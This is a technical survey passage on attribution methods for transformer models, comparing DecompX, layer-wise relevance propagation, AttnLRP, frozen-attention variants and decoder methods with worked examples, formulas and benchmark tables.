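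Part of the trouble may be that a vector's length at [CLS] is a poor guide to its effect on the prediction, because a long vector can lie in directions that the classifier ignores. Mickus and Vázquez found a related problem in translation models. They carried the contributions of the source sentence, the target sentence and the biases through the decoder, which generates the translation, and measured their lengths and directions. These measurements could vary more between training runs on the same Russian-to-English task than between models trained for different translation tasks. They conclude that such geometry reflects the model more than the sentence. The classifier's weights come from the same training run as the vectors, so passing the vectors through those weights at least converts the model's own geometry into logits.

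The advantage of including the classifier is less obvious in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024). They fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa for long texts on SST-2 and compared six attribution methods by normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DecompX with the classifier, DecompX without it and ALTI did best. The effect of leaving out the classifier may therefore depend on the model or on the details of the test.

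Other independent results are mixed. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) compared DecompX with seven other methods on a scale where 0 is the worst possible order of masking and 1 is the best. For classifiers trained on film reviews, DecompX scored highest on longer Yelp reviews, with 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa. It beat LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for many masked versions of a text. LIME's scores are also signed, so the sign alone can't explain DecompX's lead. On SNLI, a sentence-pair task much like MNLI, LIME and integrated gradients appeared to do better than DecompX. The large lead that Modarressi and colleagues found on MNLI therefore doesn't carry over to every similar dataset.

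### Uses that depend on having the vectors

DecompX produces vectors at every position, so it can explain outputs other than a single class. For example, a model that answers questions by marking a span of text has one output for the start of the answer and another for the end. Passing the vectors at those two positions through the corresponding outputs gives each input token a score for the start and a score for the end.

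Search models provide a more unusual case. A dense retriever turns a query and a document into one vector each and ranks documents by the dot product of the two. If both vectors are sums of token contributions, the dot product splits into a score for every pair of words:

$$q\cdot d=\sum_{j}\sum_{k}q_{\leftarrow j}\cdot d_{\leftarrow k}$$

Here $q_{\leftarrow j}$ is the part of the query's vector that comes from its token $j$, and $d_{\leftarrow k}$ is the part of the document's vector that comes from its token $k$. The lengths of these vectors alone couldn't give this result, because a dot product also depends on the angle between them.

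Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, used these pair scores to examine failed searches. In one map, "esteban gomez" in the query failed to match "estevao gomes" in the document. In other maps, names that came early or appeared repeatedly had extra weight, and the answer had less weight than the name in the question. The researchers then tested each pattern without attribution, on 250 queries, by comparing pairs of documents that differed in one respect. Moving the sentence with the answer away from the beginning of a document consistently lowered the document's score. Even the best retrievers preferred the document with the answer less than 10 per cent of the time when the competing document lacked the answer but combined several of these features. These experiments confirm the general patterns in the maps, but not the scores of individual words.

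Ferreira and colleagues used DecompX to check a training method that rewards a classifier when its attributions match the words people marked as important. They measured the match on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. When the reward depended on attention in the last layer, the match for those attention weights rose from 35.6 to 78.6, which on its own would have made the training look successful. But the match for DecompX barely changed (58.5 before and 58.4 after). They concluded that the model had satisfied the reward by changing its last layer, without relying more on the marked words. When they trained the rollout map to match instead, DecompX's figure rose to 76.9.

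### The cost of keeping every pair

For $n$ tokens and vectors of width $d$, each layer's output takes $n^2d$ numbers instead of the usual $nd$. A text of 512 tokens, the most BERT accepts, needs 512 × 512 × 768, or about 201 million numbers. At 32 bits each, they take up roughly 0.8 gigabytes, compared with 1.6 megabytes for the ordinary vectors. Inside the feed-forward network, where the width is 3,072, they take up 3.2 gigabytes. Memory use doesn't have to grow with depth, because an implementation can discard each layer's vectors once it has computed the next layer's. However, doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory needed.

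The feed-forward network also does about 512 times as much computation as in a normal pass, much as in Value Zeroing, because it processes 512 vectors per position instead of one. The film review requires storing only 49,152 numbers per layer, or about 0.2 megabytes, so the overhead hardly matters in experiments on short sentences.

Ferreira and colleagues could not apply DecompX or ALTI to a dataset of long film reviews. Even with batches of two texts on an Nvidia A100, a processor designed for training large models, the methods ran out of memory or took too long. Both have this difficulty because they form a vector for every pair of positions, although ALTI reduces its vectors to numbers at the end of each attention block. For a text of 4,096 tokens, a single layer's output in DecompX would take about 52 gigabytes of memory, and the hidden layer of the feed-forward network would take four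 times as much.

A user who wants only one score per token for one class doesn't need all these vectors. Because the frozen quantities make every step linear, a single backward pass from the logit gives the same scores without storing any pairs. This works if the method drops the biases or keeps them in a separate term, but not with AbsDot, whose weights depend on vectors that the backward pass doesn't compute.

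## Tracing relevance backward, and whether attention weights may be frozen

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from one number, such as the logit for "positive", and traces it back through the network to the input tokens. LRP gives each number in the network a share of the logit, called its *relevance*, then divides that share among the numbers that produced it, in proportion to what each one added. Researchers devised LRP in 2015 to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to the transformer, but only to score attention heads, so the calculation stopped before it reached the input tokens.

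### The rules for each step

LRP's guiding requirement is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the logit:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(x_i^{\ell})=F_c\quad\text{for every layer }\ell$$

Here $R(x_i^{\ell})$ is the relevance of the vector at position $i$, summed over its elements. If every step conserves relevance, the token scores are complete.

For a linear map with inputs $h_i$ and outputs $o_j=\sum_i h_iw_{ij}+b_j$, all single numbers, the rule is

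$$R(h_i)=\sum_j\frac{h_iw_{ij}}{o_j}\,R(o_j)$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and that output has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −2. A bias absorbs its own share, which then reaches no token. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator in case the output $o_j$ is close to zero.

The residual connection $u=a+x$ follows the same principle, element by element:

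$$R(a)=\frac{a}{u}\,R(u),\qquad R(x)=\frac{x}{u}\,R(u)$$

The vector $x$ also feeds the attention heads, so its full relevance is the sum of the relevance returned along both routes. Software has to collect both amounts before tracing relevance further back. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automates this with the graph of operations that machine-learning libraries already record.

Layer normalisation becomes a linear map once its standard deviation is fixed, and the linear rule then applies. Attention becomes linear in the same way if its weights are fixed. For one head with output $a_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$,

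$$R(f(x_j))=\sum_i\frac{\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)}{a_i}\,R(a_i)$$

An activation function has one input and one output, so all the relevance of the output goes to the input.

### Backward and forward give the same scores

These rules amount to gradient times input in a network with frozen quantities. Suppose that the relevance of each output of a linear map is the output times its gradient, $R(o_j)=o_j\,\partial F_c/\partial o_j$. Putting this into the linear rule cancels $o_j$:

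$$R(h_i)=h_i\sum_jw_{ij}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial o_j}=h_i\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial h_i}$$

The inputs therefore have the same property. The logit at the start also has it, because its gradient with respect to itself is 1. For an activation function, freezing the slope $g(s)/s$ gives the input the relevance $s\cdot\frac{g(s)}{s}\cdot\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial g}$, which equals the relevance of the output. Arras and colleagues prove the equivalence for each type of layer. Their version doesn't divide by $o_j$, so it needs no added constant.

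With the attention weights, standard deviations and slopes frozen, the whole network is a linear function of its embeddings plus a constant:

$$F_c=\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_k^{0}\cdot G_k+\beta$$

$G_k$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to token $k$'s embedding in the frozen network, and $\beta$ is the combined effect of all the biases. A forward method that carries $x_k^0$ alone through the frozen steps, without biases, gives exactly $x_k^{0}\cdot G_k$. A backward pass computes $G_k$ first, then takes its dot product with the embedding.

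The two calculations agree for the earlier GELU neuron with inputs of +3 and −1. The slope rule attributed 2.93 of the neuron's output to the first token and −0.98 to the second. Suppose the logit is twice that output, or 3.91. The forward calculation doubles the tokens' shares to 5.86 and −1.95. The backward calculation assigns all 3.91 to the neuron's input, then gives the tokens 3/2 and −1/2 of it, which is also 5.86 and −1.95.

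DecompX without its biases is therefore the same method as LRP with frozen attention weights, provided both use this slope. The choice of direction depends on how many numbers need explaining. One backward pass gives every token's score for one number. Apart from the attention tables, its memory use grows linearly with the length of the text. Recomputing some layers instead of storing them reduces memory further but requires a second forward pass. Explaining every element of the film review's final vectors would take 8 × 768 = 6,144 backward passes, whereas a forward method produces all the contributions at once.

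A backward pass also scores every neuron it passes through. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) used these scores to explain why the language model Phi-1.5 continues "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the highest-scoring neurons responds to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store.

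### What goes wrong without freezing

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out why ordinary gradient times input fails to conserve relevance in transformers. Because layer normalisation removes a vector's overall size, the gradient in the direction of the vector itself is almost zero. For the normalisation step alone, they derive a result equivalent to

$$\sum_iR(h_i)=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(h)}\,\sum_jR(o_j)$$

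where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$ and the variance is 1, only a millionth of the total gets through. The individual scores needn't be small, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

Attention also breaks conservation, because its output depends on the tokens through both their content and the attention weights. The error in the total relevance depends on how strongly the attention scores vary together with the vectors they weight, so some heads get too much relevance and others too little.

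To fix this, they freeze the attention weights and the standard deviations, then run gradient times input. This takes a few extra instructions in most software. They use the ordinary gradient for the activation functions, so in a GELU network their version differs slightly from the rules above.

They tested it on seven text datasets, one of molecules and one of handwritten digits. In the restoring test, they began with a text made up of unknown tokens, put back the highest-ranked words first and averaged the probability of the correct class (higher is better). In the pruning test, they removed the words with the smallest absolute scores first and measured the squared change in the logits (lower is better):

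| Method | SST-2, restoring | SST-2, pruning | IMDB, restoring | IMDB, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.738 | 1.04 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 |
| Frozen attention only | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.911 | 0.77 |
| Frozen normalisation only | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.935 | 0.69 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 |

Freezing both the attention weights and the normalisation's standard deviation gave the best result on all nine datasets in both tests. Most of the gain came from freezing the standard deviation. Once that is frozen, freezing the attention weights as well adds 0.001 to the restoring score on SST-2 and 0.004 on IMDB, with a clearer benefit in pruning. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for freezing the standard deviation but much weaker evidence for freezing attention. It also compared frozen attention only with the raw gradient,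 so there may be a better way to pass relevance through the weights.

### A token that acts only by redirecting attention

Conservation fixes the total, but it doesn't show that the frozen weights divide it correctly. Suppose an attention head at [CLS] sees two words, "hardly" and "meaningful". To keep the arithmetic simple, each value vector is a single number that adds directly to the logit: 4 for "meaningful" and 0 for "hardly". The attention scores before the softmax are 0 for "meaningful" and 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) for "hardly", which gives weights of ¼ and ¾. The head's output is

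$$\tfrac14\times4+\tfrac34\times0=1$$

Without "hardly", all the weight would go to "meaningful" and the output would be 4. The word lowers the output by 3, entirely through its key. With the weights frozen, however, "meaningful" contributes 1 and "hardly" contributes 0. These scores are complete, but they give "hardly" no credit for lowering the output. DecompX also gives "hardly" a score of 0, and so does Value Zeroing, because it would replace a value of zero with zero.

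Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, give a general formula for what freezing leaves out. They differentiate a head's output at position $r$ with respect to the vector at position $m$. Written with column vectors, the result is

$$\frac{\partial a_r}{\partial x_m}=\underbrace{\alpha_{rm}W}_{\text{value}}+\underbrace{\mathbf{1}_{m=r}\,W\Sigma_rM^{\top}}_{\text{query}}+\underbrace{\alpha_{rm}W(x_m-\mu_r)(M^{\top}x_r)^{\top}}_{\text{key}}$$

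$W$ combines the value and output matrices, and $M$ combines the query and key matrices. The vector $\mu_r$ is the attention-weighted mean of the incoming vectors, and $\Sigma_r$ is their covariance. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{m=r}$ is 1 when $m = r$ and 0 otherwise.

Freezing keeps the value term and drops the other two. In the example, the key term is the important one, because a small increase in the score of "hardly" changes the output by ¾ × (0 − 1) = −0.75 per unit. Both dropped terms vanish when all the attended vectors are the same, because moving attention between identical vectors has no effect. Freezing therefore does the least harm where a head attends to similar vectors. Across four transformer architectures, Do and Thai found small differences between vectors that shrink when the weights are fixed but grow when the weights can change in response. They measured the size of these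 differences, not their effect on a prediction.

Redirection also happens in trained models. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) discusses a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, which completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". One group of heads copies a name to the output. Another group suppresses the repeated name by changing the copying heads' queries, which alters where they attend. If the attention weights are frozen, relevance passes back through the value vectors to the copied name, but none passes back through the queries to the heads that changed them.

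### Passing relevance through the softmax

Methods still differ on whether to hold the attention weights fixed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists Ali and colleagues' method and the more recent DAVE among those that do, while AttnLRP also sends relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys.

AttnLRP begins by splitting the relevance of each product $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ equally between the attention weight and the value. The argument for equal halves comes from Shapley values: if either factor is zero, the product is zero, so neither can claim more than the other. For the softmax at one position, with attention scores $e_j$, the rule is

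$$R(e_j)=e_j\Big(R(\alpha_j)-\alpha_j\sum_kR(\alpha_k)\Big)$$

This is ordinary gradient times input for the softmax. The relevance of each score then goes half to the query and half to the key.

In the example, "meaningful" gets a relevance of 0.5 through its value, and its attention weight gets the other 0.5. The softmax rule gives the attention score of "hardly" a relevance of 1.10 × (0 − ¾ × 0.5) = −0.41. Half of this, −0.21, goes to the key of "hardly", and the rest goes to the query at [CLS]. The relevance AttnLRP gives "hardly" is correctly negative, since the word lowered the output, but it is far smaller in magnitude than the actual effect of −3.

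The scores also now total 0.09 instead of 1, and the softmax absorbs the rest as if it had a bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax gives every token some weight even when all its inputs are zero. Earlier rules forced this step to conserve the total, which caused severe numerical problems. In one Llama 2 example, they produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP and for frozen attention.

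Another weakness of the softmax rule is that the credit it gives for redirecting attention depends on the absolute level of the attention scores, which has no effect on what the head computes. Suppose both words' vectors contain a common component that lowers both scores by 1.10, to −1.10 for "meaningful" and 0 for "hardly". The weights and the output stay the same, but the rule now gives −0.41 to the score of "meaningful" and nothing to that of "hardly".

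Achtibat and colleagues compared the two approaches on several models. In the first three rows below, the figure is the area between two curves, which track the logit as they blank out the least relevant or the most relevant parts of the input first. In the last two, it is how often the highest-ranked token belonged to the marked answer in a question-answering dataset, which tests plausibility. Higher is better throughout:

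| Model and task | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16, images | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, questions | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Changing only the attention rules produced roughly half of each large gain in Llama 2 and Mixtral. Llama 2 reached 2.09 on film reviews and 9.49 on Wikipedia this way, and Mixtral reached 0.70. The rest of the gains came from rules for other products that those models compute and BERT doesn't. ViT and Flan-T5, whose layers are closest to BERT's, gained least. In ViT, a rule that dampens opposing contributions in linear layers mattered much more, raising the frozen version from 2.53 to 6.06. For image transformers, the researchers recommend skipping the softmax when speed matters.

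### Comparisons that favour different rules

Arras and colleagues compared both kinds of LRP with ALTI-Logit, a method for pre-norm models that also freezes the attention weights. ALTI-Logit splits the logit into the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, then traces only the attention outputs back to tokens, by multiplying layer maps like ALTI's.

The test used about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences per model, each with a present-tense verb and at least one misleading noun, of the opposite number, between the subject and the verb. The methods explained the gap between the logits of the two verb forms. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens when the model chose correctly:

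| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP, frozen attention | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Size of gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
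| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

Frozen attention did better in both GPT-2 models, while AttnLRP did better in BERT and, by a wide margin, in Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. In Llama, some of it may again come from products outside attention. In BERT-base, the size of the gradient did as well as AttnLRP, so the result isn't specific evidence for AttnLRP's way of handling the softmax. An attribution's agreement with the grammatical subject is evidence of plausibility, although a model that chooses correctly despite the misleading nouns has probably used the subject.

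Small errors in such a test can change its results substantially. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to another verb. On that benchmark, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank (1 if the subject ranks first, ½ if second, and so on) of about 0.60 for GPT-2 small, while Arras and colleagues measured 0.81.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) masks one token at a time in BERT-base's attention and measures the change in the logit, a test that doesn't depend on an expected answer. The masked token drops out of the softmax, so the weights on the other tokens rise, as they do when "hardly" is removed from the example. On SST, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP, even though AttnLRP ought to have an advantage in this test.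 On longer IMDB reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

When tokens were removed cumulatively, the gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves was slightly larger for AttnLRP than for frozen attention on SST (0.83 against 0.79), but larger for frozen attention on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36).

The weak correlation on SST suggests that AttnLRP's rule estimates the effect of redirection badly, not that redirection is unimportant. You et al. point to the rule's linear approximation, which describes small changes in the attention scores, but removing a token is a large change. They also object that when all scores are equal, the softmax spreads attention evenly by default, and the rule treats this default as evidence about the input. Freezing the weights improved the correlation most in the middle and late layers.

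They also object to splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors. Multiplying 2, 3 and 4 gives 24 in any order, but if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule assigns relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.79 between two small image classifiers that computed the same function but grouped the products differently. BERT has a softmax between its products, which prevents this regrouping, so the result gives reason to doubt the rule but doesn't measure its error in BERT.

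On BERT-base, AttnLRP is better at finding the subject of a verb, but freezing the attention weights gives scores that better match the effect of removing single words from film reviews. This may be partly because choosing a verb form requires attention to find the right noun among misleading ones, whereas a word like "meaningful" can support a positive classification mainly through its value vector.

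### Relevance for positions, queries and keys

A token's position can also influence a prediction. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) extends AttnLRP to give position its own relevance. In BERT, this requires only the rule for addition, because the embedding is already a sum. If the word contributes 2 to one element of an embedding and the position contributes 1, a relevance of 0.6 for that element is split into 0.4 for the word and 0.2 for the position. Leaving out the position's share breaks conservation, but a score based on the complete embedding already includes it.

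Many newer language models encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. Position then acts only through the attention weights, so a method that freezes those weights gives position no relevance. Bakish and colleagues trace relevance back to the rotations and add it to the word's score. They used a restoring test like Ali and colleagues', in which higher scores are better. On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, AttnLRP scored 0.779, relevance from position alone scored 0.771, and the two combined scored 0.796.

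The gain depends on how the published method adds the scores. It sums only the positive parts over layers and elements, so the final score no longer satisfies conservation. Without this step, the combined score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP. The experiment shows that the positional signal is informative, but not that restoring the missing share alone improves the ranking.

UNPACK, a method from Chen and colleagues, holds the attention weights fixed but still sends credit to the queries and keys. At each head, it first divides the credit among the attended positions according to what their value vectors added. It then splits each position's credit equally among the value, the key and the query. In the "Alice" and "Bob" example, this recovers the influence that frozen attention misses. When the researchers traced the credit of the name-copying heads through their queries, the heads that suppress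 the repeated name appeared in every case, with a median rank of 1.

UNPACK would still give "hardly" no credit for drawing attention away from "meaningful", because its first division of credit depends on the value vectors and the value vector for "hardly" is zero. Chen and colleagues also warn that a large contribution doesn't always mean a large causal effect. Components in GPT-2's first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the name-completion task, as a bias would. But components in the known mechanism for the task appeared much less often among the main sources of credit when the task was absent.

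## Pre-norm layers, gated feed-forward networks and other model types

Norm-based analysis, GlobEnc and DecompX all follow BERT's layer design, but newer encoders have changed much of it. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an updated BERT that accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times BERT's limit. Its base version has 22 layers and, like BERT-base, uses vectors of 768 numbers. ModernBERT normalises before each sublayer, multiplies two signals in every feed-forward neuron and has almost no biases. Normalising first and removing most biases make attribution easier, but the multiplication requires a new rule.

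### Normalisation before each sublayer

In a pre-norm layer, attention and the feed-forward network read a normalised copy of each vector, but the residual connection carries the original:

$$u_i=x_i+\mathrm{Attention}_i\big(\mathrm{LN}_1(x_1),\dots,\mathrm{LN}_1(x_n)\big),\qquad y_i=u_i+\mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{LN}_2(u_i)\big)$$

The attention half splits much as before. Leaving out biases, token $k$'s share is

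$$u_{i\leftarrow k}=x_{i\leftarrow k}+\sum_{h}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}^{h}\left(\frac{x_{j\leftarrow k}-m(x_{j\leftarrow k})}{s(x_j)}\odot\gamma_1\right)W_V^{h}W_O^{h}$$

The frozen standard deviation now belongs to the position that attention reads from, $j$, and doesn't affect the residual term. If "deep" has contributed $(0,3,0)$ to the vector at "film", that part stays $(0,3,0)$ in the next layer, which can only add to it, whereas BERT would rescale it twice. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers, and the model usually normalises it once more before the prediction.

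This also changes where freezing causes errors. In the earlier example from BERT, the context contributed $(0,3,0)$ to $(6,3,0)$, and freezing the standard deviation caused a 30 per cent error in the estimated effect of removing it. In a pre-norm layer, removing that contribution from the residual vector leaves exactly $(6,0,0)$. The error appears only in the normalised input to the next sublayer and in the last normalisation, where Baroni and colleagues measured large errors in GPT-2.

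ModernBERT also normalises the embeddings, so Warner and colleagues left out the first normalisation in the first attention layer. The embedding normalisation doesn't need to be split between tokens, because each embedding still belongs to a single token.

Many newer models, including Llama, replace layer normalisation with RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{e=1}^{d}x_e^2}}\odot\gamma$$

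For $(6,3,0)$ the divisor is 3.87, so with a scale of 1 the two shares become $(1.55,0,0)$ and $(0,0.77,0)$. They stay at right angles, whereas subtracting the means in BERT made them partly cancel. The divisor still depends on the whole vector, so freezing it causes an error, here 23 per cent of the true change. ModernBERT keeps the standard normalisation.

Some models fit neither design exactly. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma-2 also normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual vector. Splitting that output requires one more frozen divisor per sublayer, but the residual vector still passes through unscaled.

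### No biases to share out

DecompX has to divide a bias among the tokens 62 times to produce one score for BERT. ModernBERT has no biases in its normalisations or linear layers, except in the layer that predicts masked words. The tokens' contribution vectors therefore add up to the whole vector at every position without the AbsDot rule, and the sign of a score no longer depends on that rule. A bias in a classifier's last layer only adds a constant to the logit, which a method can report separately.

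### Dividing credit in a gated neuron

Each neuron in ModernBERT's feed-forward network computes two numbers from the normalised vector $\tilde z_i$. One of them, the gate, goes through GELU, and the neuron multiplies the result by the other:

$$\text{output}=g(s)\,r,\qquad s=\tilde z_i w_G,\qquad r=\tilde z_i w_U$$

This design is called GeGLU. Gemma also uses it, while Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU, which has a slightly different activation function (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025).

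Both $s$ and $r$ are sums of token contributions, but their product mixes the tokens. Suppose that at the position of "film", "deep" contributes 3 to the gate and 1 to the other signal, while "film" contributes −1 and 3. Then $s=2$, $r=4$ and the output is 1.95 × 4 = 7.82. The slope rule for ungated networks replaces $g(s)$ with $0.977s$, which leaves

$$0.977\times(3-1)\times(1+3)=0.977\times(3+9-1-3)$$

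The 3 comes from "deep" alone and the −3 from "film" alone. The 9 and the −1 belong to both tokens; the 9, for example, is the gate contribution of "deep" times the other contribution of "film".

Freezing the gate gives these joint terms to the token that supplied $r$. Splitting credit equally gives half to each token. Two more general methods, applied to the original neuron, provide a comparison:

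| Rule | "deep" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Gate frozen | 1.95 | 5.86 |
| Equal split | 6.84 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 7.30 | 0.52 |
| Shapley value | 5.64 | 2.17 |

Each row sums to the output, apart from rounding, but the frozen gate ranks the tokens in the opposite order to the other rules. Its order is wrong here, because removing "deep" from both signals lowers the output by 8.29, while removing "film" lowers it by 4.82. Freezing the gate leaves out a token's effect on opening it, much as freezing attention weights leaves out a token's effect on redirecting attention. The first two rules agree whenever each token supplies the same fraction of $s$ as of $r$.

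Ordinary gradients count the joint terms twice. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that if the scores for each factor are complete, gradient times input gives a product twice its value. To correct this, they halve the gradient through each factor. Arras and colleagues do the same for AttnLRP by writing each product as two halves and treating one half as a constant in the gradient calculation, which halves the gradient without changing the model's output. Their version ran almost twice as fast as the original AttnLRP software on BERT-base, and about 1.6 times as fast on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

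The equal split also follows from comparing two texts. If a neuron's factors are $g_1$ and $r_1$ for one text and $g_2$ and $r_2$ for the other, then

$$g_1r_1-g_2r_2=(g_1-g_2)\frac{r_1+r_2}{2}+\frac{g_1+g_2}{2}(r_1-r_2)$$

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses this identity to separate the effect of the gate from that of the other signal. If both factors are zero for the second text, each term is half of $g_1r_1$, which is the equal split.

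### Methods for decoder language models

Researchers have worked out most of these steps for decoders, and all the results below come from decoders. A decoder generates text one token at a time, and each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The logit for a possible next word is the dot product of the last position's final vector and that word's learned unembedding vector.

**ALTI-Logit.** Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use the fact that a pre-norm model's final vector is a sum. Ignoring biases and the last normalisation, the logit for word $w$, with unembedding vector $U_w$, is

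$$F_w=x_i^{0}\cdot U_w+\sum_{\ell}\Big(\sum_j a_{i\leftarrow j}^{\ell}\cdot U_w+t_i^{\ell}\cdot U_w\Big)$$

Each attention term is the amount one position adds to the logit in one layer. Since that position contains a mixture of tokens, ALTI-Logit divides the term among those tokens using ALTI's rollout from the layers below. If two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit, and "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, "upon" gets 5 + 1 = 6. The scores can be negative, unlike those of plain ALTI. Computing them takes about two forward passes.

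ALTI-Logit does not assign the feed-forward terms to input tokens, which can hide a word's influence. Ferrando and colleagues found a neuron in a late layer of GPT-2 small that favours singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that". ALTI-Logit attributes this effect to the feed-forward network and none of it to "this".

ALTI-Logit was tested on how highly it ranked the word that decides a grammatical choice, measured by mean reciprocal rank. In GPT-2 small, it scored 0.949 on sentences such as "The grandfathers of Diana drink", compared with 0.802 without rollout and 0.617 for the size of the gradient. When the deciding word came immediately before the prediction, as in "these children", rollout lowered the score from 0.737 to 0.646. On sentences where "even" makes "also" correct and "ever" wrong, ALTI-Logit scored 0.417, below both the gradient (0.785) and a random order (0.599).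 Its advantage is therefore clearest when the model must connect words that are far apart.

**DePass**, by Hong and colleagues, carries a contribution vector for every token, as DecompX does, with the attention weights and RMSNorm divisors frozen. Its softmax rule for dividing up a feed-forward neuron's output is defined for neurons with one input, but the gated neurons in the Llama models they tested have two, and the choice of input can determine the result. In the example above, a softmax over contributions to the gate gives "deep" 7.68 of the 7.82, while a softmax over contributions to $r$ gives it 0.93.

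Because DePass keeps whole vectors, it can also trace an internal signal back to the input words. Hong and colleagues trained a probe to detect untruthful states inside the model, used DePass to find the words in a misleading prompt that contributed most to them, and masked those words. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 57.5 per cent of factual questions correctly without the misinformation and 10.2 per cent with it. Masking raised the lower figure to 43.1 per cent, compared with 25.7 per cent for an earlier method that applies a probe to each word's own vector. DePass beat that method in all six models on this dataset, but in only four on a second dataset.

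*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) works backward from the unembedding vector of the predicted word. At each gated neuron, half of the credit goes through the gate, using the slope $g(s)/s$, and half through the other signal. At each attention head, half goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, using AttnLRP's approximation for the softmax. With these default weights, the published formulas are equivalent to AttnLRP's.

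To test the token scores, they replaced the highest-ranked tokens' embeddings with zeros and then, separately, all the others. The table shows how much more of the answer's probability remained, on average, when the model kept the top tokens than when it lost them. Higher is better, and the model is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Facts | Reading questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
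| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

The lead is large on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, but small on reading questions, where average attention does nearly as well. The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, which has the same rules, so it can't show an improvement over that method.

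The backward pass is much faster than DePass on long inputs, taking 129 seconds on the reading questions compared with 5,452 for DePass, with similar peak memory. But its scores are far from complete. On 200 factual prompts, their sum differed from the logit by an average of 73 per cent of the logit's size. The softmax step absorbs about 2.3 per cent of the credit in each layer, so scores can be incomplete even after a model's biases are removed if the attribution rule introduces a bias of its own.

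Jantsch and colleagues also varied the share of credit given to the values and the ungated signals. On the factual prompts, token scores worked best when this share was 50 to 70 per cent, which supports dividing credit rather than freezing either side entirely. When they scored attention heads and neurons instead of tokens, the best share was about 20 per cent, so the best division depends on what one wants to explain.

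UNPACK, by Chen and colleagues, links embeddings, attention heads and feed-forward networks in one graph, with the attention weights and neuron activations frozen. A link's strength measures how much one component contributes to another's input. UNPACK scores tokens by passing credit backward along all the links, and the graph can also show which heads the credit passed through.

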